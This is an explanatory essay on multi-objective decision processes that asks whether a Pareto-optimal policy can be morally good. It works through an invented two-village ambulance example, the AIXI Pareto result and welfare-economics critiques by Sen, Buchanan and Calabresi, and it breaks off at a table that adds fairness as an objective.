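# Pareto optimality and ethical optimality: whether a Pareto-optimal policy can count as morally good

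## Policies judged by several objectives at once

When several standards apply at once, an option is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative does at least as well by every standard and better by at least one. Economists apply this test to ways of dividing a society's goods, engineers to designs, and researchers in planning and machine learning to policies, which are rules for making a series of decisions. The word "optimal" can suggest moral approval. Welfare economics, moral philosophy and machine ethics (the study of how to build ethical considerations into the decisions of machines) all bear on whether a Pareto-optimal policy is morally good.

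Most decisions serve conflicting aims. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a water reservoir whose operators want to generate power, supply farmers and avoid floods. A common shortcut is to score each aim and add up the scores. Hayes and colleagues object that the sum hides the trade-off. If a robot breaks a vase, an engineer looking at a single score may learn only that swerving would have lowered it by 3.451 points. With separate scores, the engineer might learn that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%, and people can then debate whether that risk would have been worth taking.

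### A decision process with several rewards

The Markov decision process is the standard model for a series of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. At each step, the world is in some state and the decision-maker takes an action. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Each step also yields a reward, a number that measures how well the step went. In a multi-objective Markov decision process, each step instead yields a list of numbers, one for each objective. An objective is any criterion on which a policy gets a separate score.

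An ambulance service fits this model well. *Efficiency and Fairness in Ambulance Planning* (Jagtenberg, 2016) describes how a call usually goes. A dispatcher finds out where the patient is and how urgent the case is, then picks a vehicle, almost always the closest idle one. The crew treats the patient, drives to a hospital if necessary, then returns to a base or waiting site. Researchers most often measure the service by how many calls an ambulance reaches within a set time.

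Suppose one ambulance serves two villages. The state includes where the ambulance is, whether it is busy and which patients are waiting. The actions are to send it to a patient, move it to another waiting site or leave it where it is. The timing of new calls and the length of each drive are random. The reward is (1, 0) when the ambulance reaches a patient from the first village in time, (0, 1) when it reaches a patient from the second village in time, and (0, 0) at every other step.

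In symbols, following Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, the model consists of a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, a reward function $\mathbf{R}(s,a,s')$ whose output is a vector of $n$ numbers, a probability distribution $\mu$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state the probability of taking each action there. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The value vector of a policy is

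$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mu}\big[\mathbf{r}_1+\gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2+\gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3+\cdots\big].$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the reward vector from step $t$. The value vector is the sum of these reward vectors, with later ones shrunk by the discount factor $\gamma$, averaged over all the courses of events that chance might produce. Its entry $V_i^{\pi}$ is the policy's expected discounted total on objective $i$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that comes ten steps later counts for about 35% of an immediate one.

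Roijers and colleagues note that when the process stops after a fixed number of steps, the total is typically a plain sum without discounting. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) gives the policy in this finite version a separate decision rule for each step, so that it can act differently as the end approaches. A plain sum suits the ambulance example, where the period is a month and an entry of 10 means that the ambulance reaches ten emergencies in time on average. Discounting would be hard to defend here, because even a mild factor of 0.999 an hour would make a patient at the end of a 30-day month count about half as much as one at the beginning.

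### Dominance and the Pareto front

Policy $\pi$ Pareto-dominates policy $\pi'$ if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi}\succ_P\mathbf{V}^{\pi'}\iff \big(\forall i:\;V_i^{\pi}\ge V_i^{\pi'}\big)\;\wedge\;\big(\exists i:\;V_i^{\pi}>V_i^{\pi'}\big).$$

The name comes from Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer and economist who used the idea in his studies of economic efficiency and the distribution of income. A policy is Pareto-optimal, or undominated, if no feasible policy dominates it. (Hayes and colleagues also use "undominated" more broadly, for any policy that comes out best under some admissible way of turning its vector into a single number.)

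The Pareto front is the set of all Pareto-optimal policies, or of their value vectors. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) uses "Pareto set" for the policies and "Pareto front" for the vectors. The distinction matters for moral evaluation because two policies can behave quite differently and still have the same vector. Dominance cannot distinguish between such policies, since it compares only the vectors.

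The figures in the following example are invented. Each policy's vector gives, for each village, the expected number of emergencies per month that the ambulance reaches in time.

| Policy | What it does | First village | Second village | Ever breaks a promise to a waiting patient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | favours the first village | 10 | 1 | yes |
| B | favours the second village | 1 | 10 | yes |
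| C | serves both alike, and may turn back from a patient to take another call | 5 | 5 | yes |
| D | serves both alike, and never turns back once a patient has heard that help is coming | 4 | 4 | never |
| M | tosses a coin at the start of each month between A and B | 5.5 | 5.5 | yes |

With M left out for now, the Pareto front consists of A, B and C. C dominates D because its value is 5 in both villages, while D's is 4. There is no dominance in any other pair. In the first village, A does better than C and C does better than B, and in the second village this order is reversed.

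A is undominated and D is not, but A does not dominate D, because the second village gets four timely arrivals a month under D and one under A. A policy is on the Pareto front if no alternative dominates it, but it can still do worse on some objectives than a policy off the front. Hayes and colleagues note that value vectors give only a partial ordering of policies, so choosing one requires further information about how the objectives rank or trade off.

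If M, which flips a coin between A and B, is also allowed, its expected value is half of (10, 1) plus half of (1, 10), or (5.5, 5.5). M therefore dominates C as well as D. The Pareto front among the five policies becomes A, B and M, so C is no longer Pareto optimal even though its own values have not changed.

The literature is divided on whether to allow random policies. Roijers and colleagues see no reason to rule them out in most applications, but say that flipping a coin over a patient's clinical treatment may be inappropriate. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, exclude them, partly for simplicity and partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. A random policy's average can also hide unequal outcomes. In any one month M is either A or B, so one of the villages can expect only one timely arrival. Deschamps,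 Chaput and Matignon, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, describe the same problem with a delivery truck that picks at random, for each run, between two policies that favour different clients. The average is fair, but on every run one client goes without.

Real ambulance planners, however, have seriously considered something close to M. Jagtenberg and Mason (2020), in *Improving fairness in ambulance planning by time sharing*, propose dividing time between several good arrangements of the vehicles so that coverage does not always favour the same regions, and they calculate the proportions for a Dutch provider. Their scheme fixes the shares of time, whereas M leaves each month to chance. A rota that alternated A and B would match M's average over a year, but it is not one of the five policies. Because much depends on whether M is allowed, each later use of the example specifies whether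 it is included.

### What an objective can stand for

The definition of dominance does not specify what the numbers in the vector measure. Moral conclusions depend on what they measure, and researchers have chosen very different quantities.

The entries may be the welfare of different persons. Dominance then means that one policy is better for someone and worse for no one. The Pareto principle holds that such a policy is better overall, but this is a moral claim that does not follow from the formula. In the ambulance example, each score counts arrivals in a whole village, so a policy can dominate at the level of villages and still be worse for some person. C reaches more patients than D in both villages, and before the month begins every villager may have a better chance of being reached under C. But if the ambulance turns back from a patient under C, that patient fares worse than he would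 have under D.

The entries may instead measure private aims. Deschamps and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car scored on speed, cost saving and comfort. If one way of driving dominates another on those scores, the passenger has a reason to prefer it, but a pedestrian does not, because no entry measures what happens to pedestrians. In another of their examples, a delivery truck earns (1, 0) for a delivery to one client and (0, 1) for a delivery to the other, the same rewards as in the example of the two villages. But the company scores the clients separately because it does not want to lose a contract, so the moral situation is different even though the mathematics is identical.

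A third use, which Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) recommend in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, gives each virtue or value its own component of the reward, so that conflicts between, say, safety and fairness stay visible. One policy then dominates another if it achieves more of at least one value on the list and no less of any other. That is a good reason to prefer it only if more of each value is always better and the list is complete. Both conditions can fail. Ghasemi and Crowley describe virtue ethics as typically seeking a mean between extremes. A policy can be too generous, so a score for generosity would have to measure closeness to the right amount. The list can also be incomplete. The ambulance vector, for example, has no entry for kept promises. If one is added, C no longer dominates D, because D scores higher on it than any other policy.

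The objectives can also be the verdicts of rival moral theories. Kolker and colleagues work through an old dilemma in which Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla's house without permission. If each death is scored at −10, stealing at once has an expected utility of −5, which includes the risk that Carla dies without her insulin. Waiting two hours for the next delivery gives Hal a 16% chance of survival, for an expected utility of −8.4. A utilitarian using these figures prefers theft, but a theory that treats theft as a breach of duty can rank waiting higher, so neither policy dominates. When one policy does dominate another, no theory ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher, but this is significant only if the theories included are worth considering. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of theories to the owners, regulators or affected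 people who must approve the system.

Ghasemi and Crowley observe that moral theories typically share no common numerical scale, so any sum of their scores depends on arbitrary units. Dominance avoids this problem because it never adds scores across objectives. It does need a usable score within each objective, and a value vector also assumes that the score can be meaningfully added over time and averaged over possible outcomes. This assumption easily holds for numbers of patients but may not hold for duties.

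A vector can also combine objectives of different kinds. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes multi-objective models as a popular way to bring a moral dimension into a decision problem, and Deschamps and colleagues describe work with two objectives, one individual and one ethical. Pareto dominance treats the two objectives equally, so a policy that gives up some of its ethical score for individual gain can still be Pareto-optimal.

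### Three senses of a morally good policy

In the weakest sense, a morally good policy is a permissible one, meaning that it violates no moral requirement. Permissibility is pass or fail, and many policies may pass, including some that are far from the best, or none may. Kolker and colleagues raise the possibility that no policy passes in Ethically Compliant Autonomous Systems, a framework that maximises an ordinary, non-moral reward subject to a moral principle that the policy must satisfy.

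A more demanding sense requires the policy to be morally at least as good as every alternative. Roijers and colleagues define an optimal policy this way for a single objective. With one score and a fixed starting point, a policy that nothing beats is automatically at least as good as all the others. With several scores, a policy can be undominated without being at least as good as every other policy on every score. Nothing dominates A, for example, but A does worse than B in the second village. On the two village scores alone, none of the policies A to D is at least as good as all the rest, with or without M. One of them could be morally at least as good as all the rest only under a further moral ranking.

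In machine ethics, a good policy is often one that does best on an objective the designers have designated as moral. An "ethical-optimal" policy must also do best on the agent's individual objective among the policies that do best on the moral one. Which policy counts as good therefore depends on which objective the designers designate as moral. If that objective is to keep promises to waiting patients, D is the best of the five policies, even though C dominates it on the village scores. If it is the number of timely arrivals in the second village, B is the best.

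The same policy can meet one of these standards and fail another. If a promise to a waiting patient is strictly binding, D is the only permissible policy in the table. If keeping such promises is valuable but not obligatory, and nothing else forbids A, B or C, all four policies are permissible. D is still the best at keeping promises, but whether it is at least as good as C depends on how the promises it keeps compare with the two additional emergencies that C reaches in time each month.

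## Pareto optimality and what it guarantees

What Pareto optimality guarantees a decision-maker depends on how he ranks policies. Suppose he uses a scalarisation, a function $f$ that turns each value vector into a single number, and prefers the policy with the highest number. $f$ is strictly increasing if its output rises whenever one entry of the vector rises and no other entry falls. Roijers and colleagues call this a minimal constraint and find it hard to think of a function that violates it without an unnatural notion of reward.

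### Maximising a strictly increasing function

Any policy that maximises a strictly increasing function $f$ of the objective values is Pareto-optimal. Suppose $\pi$ maximises $f$ but some feasible policy $\pi'$ dominates it. Then $\pi'$ is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so $f(\mathbf{V}^{\pi'})>f(\mathbf{V}^{\pi})$, which contradicts the assumption that $\pi$ maximises $f$. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the same argument for costs instead of rewards. It adds that if policies may be random, a mixture of Pareto-optimal deterministic policies can always match the best policy, and the mixture needs no more policies than there are objectives, so two are enough in the case of two villages.

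The word "strictly" matters because a dominated policy can maximise a function that merely never falls when an entry rises. Roijers and colleagues point to the function that gives every policy a score of zero, which every policy maximises. A less trivial example is the function that scores a policy only by its value for the worse-served village. It would give C's vector (5, 5) and the vector (5, 6) the same score, although the second dominates the first.

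The converse also holds on a finite set: every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some strictly increasing function. Let $\mathbf{v}^*$ be the vector of a Pareto-optimal policy, and score every vector $\mathbf{x}$ by

$$f(\mathbf{x})=\min_i\,(x_i-v_i^*)+\varepsilon\sum_i (x_i-v_i^*),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The sum makes the function strictly increasing, and $\mathbf{v}^*$ itself scores 0. Any other feasible vector must fall short of $\mathbf{v}^*$ somewhere, because otherwise it would dominate it, so its first term is negative. In a finite set there is a smallest such shortfall, and a small enough $\varepsilon$ keeps the sum from making up for it. Every other vector therefore scores below 0. Applied to C with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and M left out, the function gives C 0, D −1.2, and A and B −3.9 each. It closely resembles the Tchebycheff function, which measures how far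 a policy falls short of an ideal point. Roijers and colleagues cite a proof by Perny and Weng (2010) that different weights in that function can pick out every policy on the front.

Together, the two results show that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when some strictly increasing function selects it. Someone who accepts only that more timely arrivals are better in each village can therefore discard D, but has no grounds yet for discarding A, B or C. But being selected by some such function is only a weak recommendation, because the function that selects C was built around C, and the same method works for A or B. The proof doesn't require the function to be one that a reasonable person would use.

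The guarantee also covers only rankings that depend solely on the vector. A ranking that accounts for broken promises can put D first without contradicting either result.

### Policies that no weighted sum selects

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes weighted sums as by far the most popular scalarisations for multi-objective decision processes. With positive weights they are strictly increasing, so whatever they select is Pareto-optimal. But they cannot select everything on the front. Give the first village a weight of $w$, between 0 and 1, and the second village the rest:

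$$\text{A: } 10w+(1-w)=1+9w,\qquad \text{B: } w+10(1-w)=10-9w,\qquad \text{C: } 5w+5(1-w)=5.$$

The scores of A and B always add up to 11, so one of them is always at least 5.5. C therefore never wins, even when M is left out and nothing dominates C. Some other strictly increasing functions do select C in that case. For example, multiplying the two village scores gives 25 for C, 16 for D, and 10 each for A and B.

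A Pareto-optimal policy is supported if some positive weighted sum selects it, and unsupported otherwise. On a graph with one village on each axis, all vectors with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Raising the sum moves the line outwards, and the selected policy is the last point it touches. C lies below the segment joining A and B, so the line always reaches A or B after passing C.

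Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mining company with three possible sites. Two yield a single mineral each, and the third yields both in smaller quantities. The owner may prefer the third because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, yet maximising a weighted sum may never select it, whatever the weights. Deschamps and colleagues show that the same can happen with a self-driving car that trades speed against comfort.

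Algorithms that return several policies are usually designed to find a coverage set, which contains at least one best policy for every scalarisation of a given kind. Without M, {A, B} covers all positive weighted sums and is a convex coverage set. Covering all strictly increasing functions requires {A, B, C}, which is a Pareto coverage set. A Pareto coverage set needs only one policy for each vector on the front. Deschamps and colleagues warn that some papers use the two terms interchangeably even though their methods can find only convex coverage sets. A reader who mistook the output of such a method for the whole front would wrongly conclude that C was dominated.

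### Dependence on the feasible set

Once M is available, C is dominated. The coin toss in M need not be fair. If the service chooses A for the month with probability $p$ and B otherwise, the expected vector is $(1+9p,\;10-9p)$, and any $p$ from 4/9 to 5/9 gives a policy that dominates C. If every value of $p$ is available, the front is the whole segment from A to B.

This is an instance of a general result. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) shows that when policies may be random, the achievable vectors form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents, and the front lies on its boundary. A policy can be unsupported only if the set of achievable vectors has a dent. Accordingly, *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) finds that weighted sums reach every Pareto-optimal policy when policies may be random, but can miss some when policies must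 be deterministic.

A weighted sum can reach M only in a tie. M has the highest weighted sum only at $w=0.5$, where A, B and every other mixture of the two also score 5.5.

Roijers and colleagues conclude that an algorithm needs to compute a Pareto coverage set only when policies must be deterministic and the scalarisation may be non-linear, even though the Pareto front is the standard solution for problems with several objectives. They had not seen this stated before. In other settings a convex coverage set is enough, because mixtures of its policies can supply the rest of the front. This relies on scoring a mixture by its average, which raises a separate question about fairness.

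Allowing deterministic policies that depend on the time step can also enlarge the feasible set. In an example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from White (1982), a decision process has one state and three actions, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Among policies that take the same action at every step, always choosing the third is Pareto-optimal. A policy that alternates between the first two dominates it whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. With a factor of 0.9, always taking the third action gives a discounted return of (10, 10), while alternating gives about (15.8, 14.2).

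Removing options, by contrast, can make a dominated policy Pareto-optimal. If C and M were both unavailable, nothing would dominate D, so D would be Pareto-optimal without any change in how it treats patients. Adding options can make a Pareto-optimal policy dominated, but never the reverse. A planner who leaves C off the list of proposals can therefore be right that D is Pareto-optimal among them, but whether D is Pareto-optimal for the service depends on whether C could have been included.

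### What Pareto optimality leaves open

A Pareto-optimal policy need not be better than a dominated one. For instance, A does not dominate D, and a strictly increasing function can rank D higher. Multiplying the village scores gives D 16 and A 10. Maximising this product would never select D while C was available, but it would select D if the only options were A and D. The theorem about maximising applies only to the top of a ranking. Further down, Pareto-optimal and dominated policies can come in almost any order, as long as each dominated policy ranks below those that dominate it.

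Pareto optimality is also easy to confuse with Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement is a change from one policy to another that dominates it, so it depends on the starting policy. Pareto optimality does not, because it compares a policy with all its feasible alternatives. Suppose the service currently runs D. A is on the front, but switching to it loses the second village three timely arrivals a month, so the switch is not a Pareto improvement. Switching to C is a Pareto improvement, and it remains one when M is available, even though C is then not on the front.

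If the set of policies is finite, every dominated policy is dominated by some policy on the Pareto front. One can keep moving to a policy that dominates the current one, and because this sequence can never return to an earlier policy, it must end at one that nothing dominates. D is therefore inefficient, but that doesn't justify replacing it with whichever member of the front the planner likes best. D's inefficiency is a reason to move to C or M, while adopting A needs a separate argument.

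Pareto optimality also does not rank the policies on the front, but this does not mean they are equally good. Whether a policy is on the front does not depend on the size of the differences between policies. Suppose a new policy had the vector (9.9, 9). It would dominate C, D and M, but A would stay on the front because it has a tenth of an arrival more in the first village, even though it has eight fewer in the second.

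Approximate fronts, which Roijers and colleagues describe, partly remedy such cases. They keep a smaller set of policies such that, for every feasible policy, some policy in the set is at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ worse on any objective. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the set could include the new policy in place of A. But approximate fronts are meant to save computation and avoid near-duplicates, and choosing $\varepsilon$ already means deciding which losses are too small to matter.

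### How the front grows with the number of objectives

Dominance requires agreement among all the objectives, and agreement becomes rarer as their number grows. A standard way to measure this is to give $n$ options independent random scores on $d$ objectives, with no ties, and ask how many are undominated on average. Jon Bentley and three co-authors studied the question in *On the Average Number of Maxima in a Set of Vectors and Applications* (1978). If $E_d(n)$ is the average number, then

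$$E_1(n)=1,\qquad E_d(n)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{E_{d-1}(k)}{k}.$$

This follows from ranking the options from best to worst on the first objective. Only the options ranked above the $k$-th can dominate it, and they all do better on the first objective. So the $k$-th option is Pareto-optimal if none of them dominates it on the remaining $d-1$ objectives. On average, $E_{d-1}(k)$ of the first $k$ options are undominated on those objectives, and each is equally likely to be one of them, so the $k$-th option is Pareto-optimal with probability $E_{d-1}(k)/k$.

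With two objectives, the formula becomes $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n$. For 1,000 options that is about 7.5, so dominance eliminates more than 99% of them. With three objectives, about 29 remain; with five, about 157; and with ten, about 765.

Ilienko and Jin (2026) show in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* where this growth ends. Once the number of objectives rises sufficiently far above roughly $2.885\ln n$, the chance that even one of the $n$ options is dominated tends to zero as $n$ grows. For 1,000 options, the threshold is about 20 objectives. A rough calculation shows why. One option beats another on all 20 objectives with probability $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million, and 1,000 options form 999,000 ordered pairs, so on average there is slightly less than one case of dominance in the whole set.

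Real problems can come close to this. Hayes and colleagues cite a study that lists some seventeen objectives for buying a single tank. If 1,000 tank designs had independent random scores on seventeen objectives, dominance would eliminate fewer than eight of them on average.

Real scores are not independent. If some designs are better made than others, they will tend to do well on many objectives at once, and dominance will eliminate more options. It will eliminate fewer when the objectives conflict, and with two exactly opposed objectives and no ties, every option is on the front. The random model is a benchmark, and its figures don't predict the result for any particular service or purchase.

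The Pareto test is awkward for moral purposes because the more fully the vector describes what matters morally, the fewer policies the test is likely to rule out. Apart from exact ties, adding a missing objective can only enlarge the front, as adding kept promises does by bringing in D. Scoring each resident separately, instead of each village, would make dominance even harder to achieve.

### When every policy is Pareto-optimal

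In one well-known case, Pareto optimality rules out no policies. The case concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Hutter. AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it gives a prior weight to every computable environment (roughly, any world that a computer program could simulate) and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto-optimal when each environment counts as a separate objective, scored by the reward a policy would earn there. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every policy is Pareto-optimal in this sense.

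Their proof uses what they call "buddy environments". Suppose some policy $\tilde\pi$ dominates $\pi$. Then $\tilde\pi$ gets more reward in at least one environment, so the two policies must act differently after some shared history of actions and observations, while rewards are still available. We can construct an environment that reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the next action is the one $\pi$ would take, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment $\pi$ does better than $\tilde\pi$, so $\tilde\pi$ does not dominate it.

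The buddy environment belongs to the class because a program can run it using only the finite history and one action, even if no program could compute $\pi$ as a whole. Leike and Hutter add that it needs only finitely many states, so the result also holds for much smaller classes of environments. An ambulance that never leaves its base would be Pareto-optimal by this standard, because in some computable world the first departure ends all reward.

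Weighting the environments restores a ranking, but the ranking then depends on the weights. Leike and Hutter show that any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under a suitable choice of prior weights, and one of their examples is a policy that does nothing.

The theorem is about performance across possible environments, not conflicts between values within one world, so it does not directly apply to trade-offs between villages or between promises and rescues. The proof carries over only to a list of objectives in which, for every policy and every rival that might dominate it, at least one objective scores the policy higher than the rival. The two village scores do not meet this condition, since neither is higher for D than for C. A list of every conceivable moral theory might meet it, because for any policy one can describe a theory on which that policy is right and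 all others are wrong.

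## Why a Pareto-optimal policy can be morally bad

*Online Cake Cutting* (2010) notes that giving a whole cake to one player is Pareto-optimal. If that player values every slice, giving anyone else a share would make him worse off. Most people would still want a reason for giving him the whole cake.

The argument that Pareto optimality is not enough for moral goodness has two premises. The first is that a policy's goodness depends at least partly on how it distributes benefits and burdens, whether it respects rights and how it treats people. The second is that dominance compares policies one objective at a time, without weighing a gain on one objective against a loss on another or counting anything left out of the objective vector. It follows that a policy can be unjust in ways that don't affect whether it is dominated, so an unjust policy and a just one can both be Pareto-optimal.

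### Applying the argument to policy A

Suppose the two villages are the same size and each has twelve emergencies a month. Under A, the ambulance reaches ten emergencies in time in the first village but only one in the second. Under C, it reaches five in each. If M is excluded, both policies are Pareto-optimal. But if people in equal need have roughly equal claims on a public ambulance, A is unjust in a way that C is not.

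This judgement relies on facts that the vector does not contain. If the first village had 120 emergencies a month and the second had twelve, A would reach one in twelve emergencies in each village. The second village's complaint would then be much weaker, although A's vector would still be (10, 1).

A defender of A could reply that it reaches eleven patients a month and C only ten. That is a serious argument, but it relies on adding the villages together, which the Pareto test does not do. A would still be Pareto-optimal if a policy with the vector (9.9, 9) were available, even though that policy would reach 18.9 patients a month in total. So even someone who cares only about the total cannot treat Pareto optimality as sufficient for a policy to be morally good.

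The same holds for rights. If promises to waiting patients are strictly binding, only D is permissible, and D is not on the front for the two village scores, whether or not M is available. (Sen also argued that individual rights, such as the right to read a book that others disapprove of, can conflict with the Pareto principle itself, as *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) recounts.)

How a policy treats people can also matter apart from its results. One dispatcher might favour the first village because the road to the second is bad, and another because he despises the people in the second. If both produce (10, 1), their policies get the same result on the Pareto test, but the dispatcher who acts from contempt wrongs the villagers in a way that the other does not.

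The economist Amartya Sen wrote in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that a society can be Pareto-optimal and still be "perfectly disgusting". His example was an economy where some people live in luxury while others nearly starve, which is Pareto-optimal as long as nobody can help the starving without taking something from the rich. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives a starker example, a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. If having the cake counts as an objective, both options are Pareto-optimal, because each does better than the other on at least one objective.

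According to HET Website's *The Paretian System*, a history of welfare economics, Pareto was pleased to find that competitive markets reach what is now called a Pareto optimum. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell soon objected that this did not make the result satisfactory for society, because there are infinitely many such optima and the market's need not be the best one.

Economists adopted such an undemanding test to avoid comparing utility across people. Pareto held that adding or comparing different people's utility makes no sense, because utility only represents the order in which one person ranks things. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) explains that Pareto dominance requires no such comparison and ignores how strongly anyone prefers one outcome to another. But a complaint about distribution usually needs a comparison, for instance between what the second village loses under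 A and what the first one gains. The notes conclude that Pareto-efficient solutions "need not be fair at all".

*Equity and the Pareto Principle*, a philosophical essay, quotes an encyclopedia entry by Sean Ingham, who writes that economists typically regard Pareto optimality as an indisputable condition for good laws and policies, but that few would call it sufficient. The remaining dispute is over whether something close to Pareto optimality can still account for most of what makes a policy morally good.

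### Efficiency first, justice separately

One defence treats Pareto optimality as a filter. The planner first discards every dominated policy, then chooses the most just of those that remain. On this view, it is no criticism of the filter that A passes, because the filter is not meant to determine the final choice.

The second fundamental theorem of welfare economics is the best support for this defence. Under certain conditions, a competitive market can produce any Pareto-optimal distribution of goods, provided the government first redistributes what people own. A society could therefore become more equal without accepting waste. According to an article on Econlib, an economics website, some economists took this to mean that a political plan would settle what is just and a market would carry it out.

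The theorem needs some strong assumptions, the most important here being that the government can move wealth between people without losing any of it. The government would need taxes that nobody can reduce by behaving differently, which in practice means knowing a great deal about each person. A tax on earnings does not qualify, because people may respond by working less.

Suppose one economic policy gives two people incomes of 90 and 20, and another gives them 50 each. If nothing is lost in transfers, the first policy is the better starting point even for an egalitarian, since moving 35 from the richer person to the poorer one leaves both with 55. Now suppose that half of every transfer is lost. To equalise incomes, the government has to take about 46.7 from the richer person to give the poorer one 23.3, which leaves both with about 43.3. Both would have been better off under the second policy.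 The first policy followed by a transfer can give each person at least 50 only if no more than a quarter of the transfer is lost.

The problem is worse with ambulances, because the first village cannot hand over four of its timely arrivals at the end of the month. It could pay the second village, but money paid to a dead patient's family does not replace a rescue. Whoever chooses the policy has to consider fairness between the villages when choosing it, because no later transfer can supply that fairness.

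The filter defence is right that discarding dominated policies loses nothing of value if the vector includes everything that matters. But it gives up the claim that Pareto-optimal policies are good, because choosing among them requires a separate theory of justice. *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (2020) similarly argues that choosing a point on the front already answers the question of fairness.

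### Mutual gain and consent

Another defence appeals to agreement. If a change makes someone better off and no one worse off, nobody has a self-interested reason to refuse it. The economist James Buchanan built a political theory on this idea. In *Positive Economics, Welfare Economics, and Political Economy* (1959), he argued that economists cannot observe whether a change would benefit everyone. They can only propose it, with compensation for those who would otherwise lose, and see whether everyone agrees. Unanimous agreement is evidence that nobody loses, and requiring it guarantees that nobody is forced to accept the change.

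On this view, a Pareto-optimal arrangement is one that people cannot unanimously agree to change. Such an arrangement is attractive if they reached it through a series of free agreements, but Pareto optimality does not require that history. If the ambulance service now runs D, the second village would veto a move to A. If the service already runs A, the first village would veto a move to C. Under the unanimity rule, whether the villages have A therefore depends on which policy they started with, even though A treats them the same way in both cases.

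Even real consent to A might not count for much. Suppose the service has until now reached nine emergencies a month in the first village and none in the second. A improves on this for both villages, and the second might well vote for it, because one timely arrival is better than none. Its vote would show that A is better than what came before, but not that the village had a fair choice. Crooked Timber's *Economics as a moral science* (2013) raises this objection against the economist Gregory Mankiw, arguing that the Pareto criterion leaves open whether the starting point was fair or legitimate. The criterion also counts a change as an improvement if the very rich gain while people in misery stay as they are, which people who think some inequalities are bad in themselves need not accept.

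Buchanan's answer was that any agreed change has to begin from the existing state of affairs, though he did not claim that this state was just. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), he and Gordon Tullock also applied the demand for unanimity to constitutional rules instead of individual decisions. People who do not know how future decisions will affect them might all accept rules that allow some decisions to go against them. This is a much better reply than an appeal to the status quo, but it makes the moral case for a policy depend on the rules and the circumstances in which they were adopted, neither of which can be inferred from the policy's place on the Pareto front.

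An exchange also often affects people who have not consented to it. *Equity and the Pareto Principle* gives the example of Fred and Roger freely agreeing that Roger will sell Fred a slave, Shalimar. Both traders gain, but Shalimar may be far worse off. Strictly speaking, this is not a Pareto improvement, because she counts too. But *Equity and the Pareto Principle* argues that once we include everyone affected, Pareto improvements are extremely rare, and its author cannot think of one among large-scale policy decisions. The economist Roy Harrod made a similar point in 1938. Economists had long recommended repealing Britain's Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, but repeal hurt some producers. Harrod argued that if economists may never weigh one person's gain against another's loss, they can recommend hardly anything.

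In *The Pointlessness of Pareto* (1991), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi started from Ronald Coase's observation that if bargaining cost nothing, people would keep making deals until no mutual gain was left. In reality, people have to find each other, gather information, negotiate and enforce agreements. Calabresi argued that these costs are as real as the cost of labour or materials. If we count them among the limits on what is feasible, then people have already made every mutually beneficial change that was worth its cost, and society is already Pareto-optimal. Improving on that takes new knowledge or a new way of organising things, which will almost always leave somebody worse off. We therefore can't use the Pareto criterion to avoid judging who should gain and who should lose.

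A service might run D even though C would reach more patients in both villages. On Calabresi's view, there must be some reason it has not switched. Perhaps nobody has thought of C, or retraining the dispatchers would cost more than the villages are willing to pay. If such obstacles count as real limits, C is not available and D is Pareto-optimal.

This conclusion can be disputed, because treating ignorance as a cost like any other makes it nearly true by definition that people never miss a mutual gain. A planner who points out C to a service that had overlooked it has still done something useful. Calabresi's argument is strongest against using Pareto optimality as praise, because if the label covers every arrangement that people have not yet found worth changing, it also covers unjust ones.

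### Adding fairness as an objective

A third defence is that the vector of objectives is incomplete. On this view, if A looks unjust, the planner must have left out fairness and should add it. The same goes for rights, promises or anything else that matters morally. This defence is hard to dismiss because many complaints about Pareto optimality are about missing objectives.

Suppose the service adds a fairness score to the two village scores. The fairness score is the negative of the gap between the villages' expected timely arrivals, calculated once that month's arrangement is known, so the best possible score is zero. M scores −9 because it runs either A or B each month.

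| Policy | First village | Second village | Fairness | On the front without fairness? | On the front with fairness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | −9 | yes | yes |
| B | 1 | 10 | −9 | yes | yes |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | no | yes |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | no | no |
| M | 5.5 | 5.5 | −9 | yes | yes |

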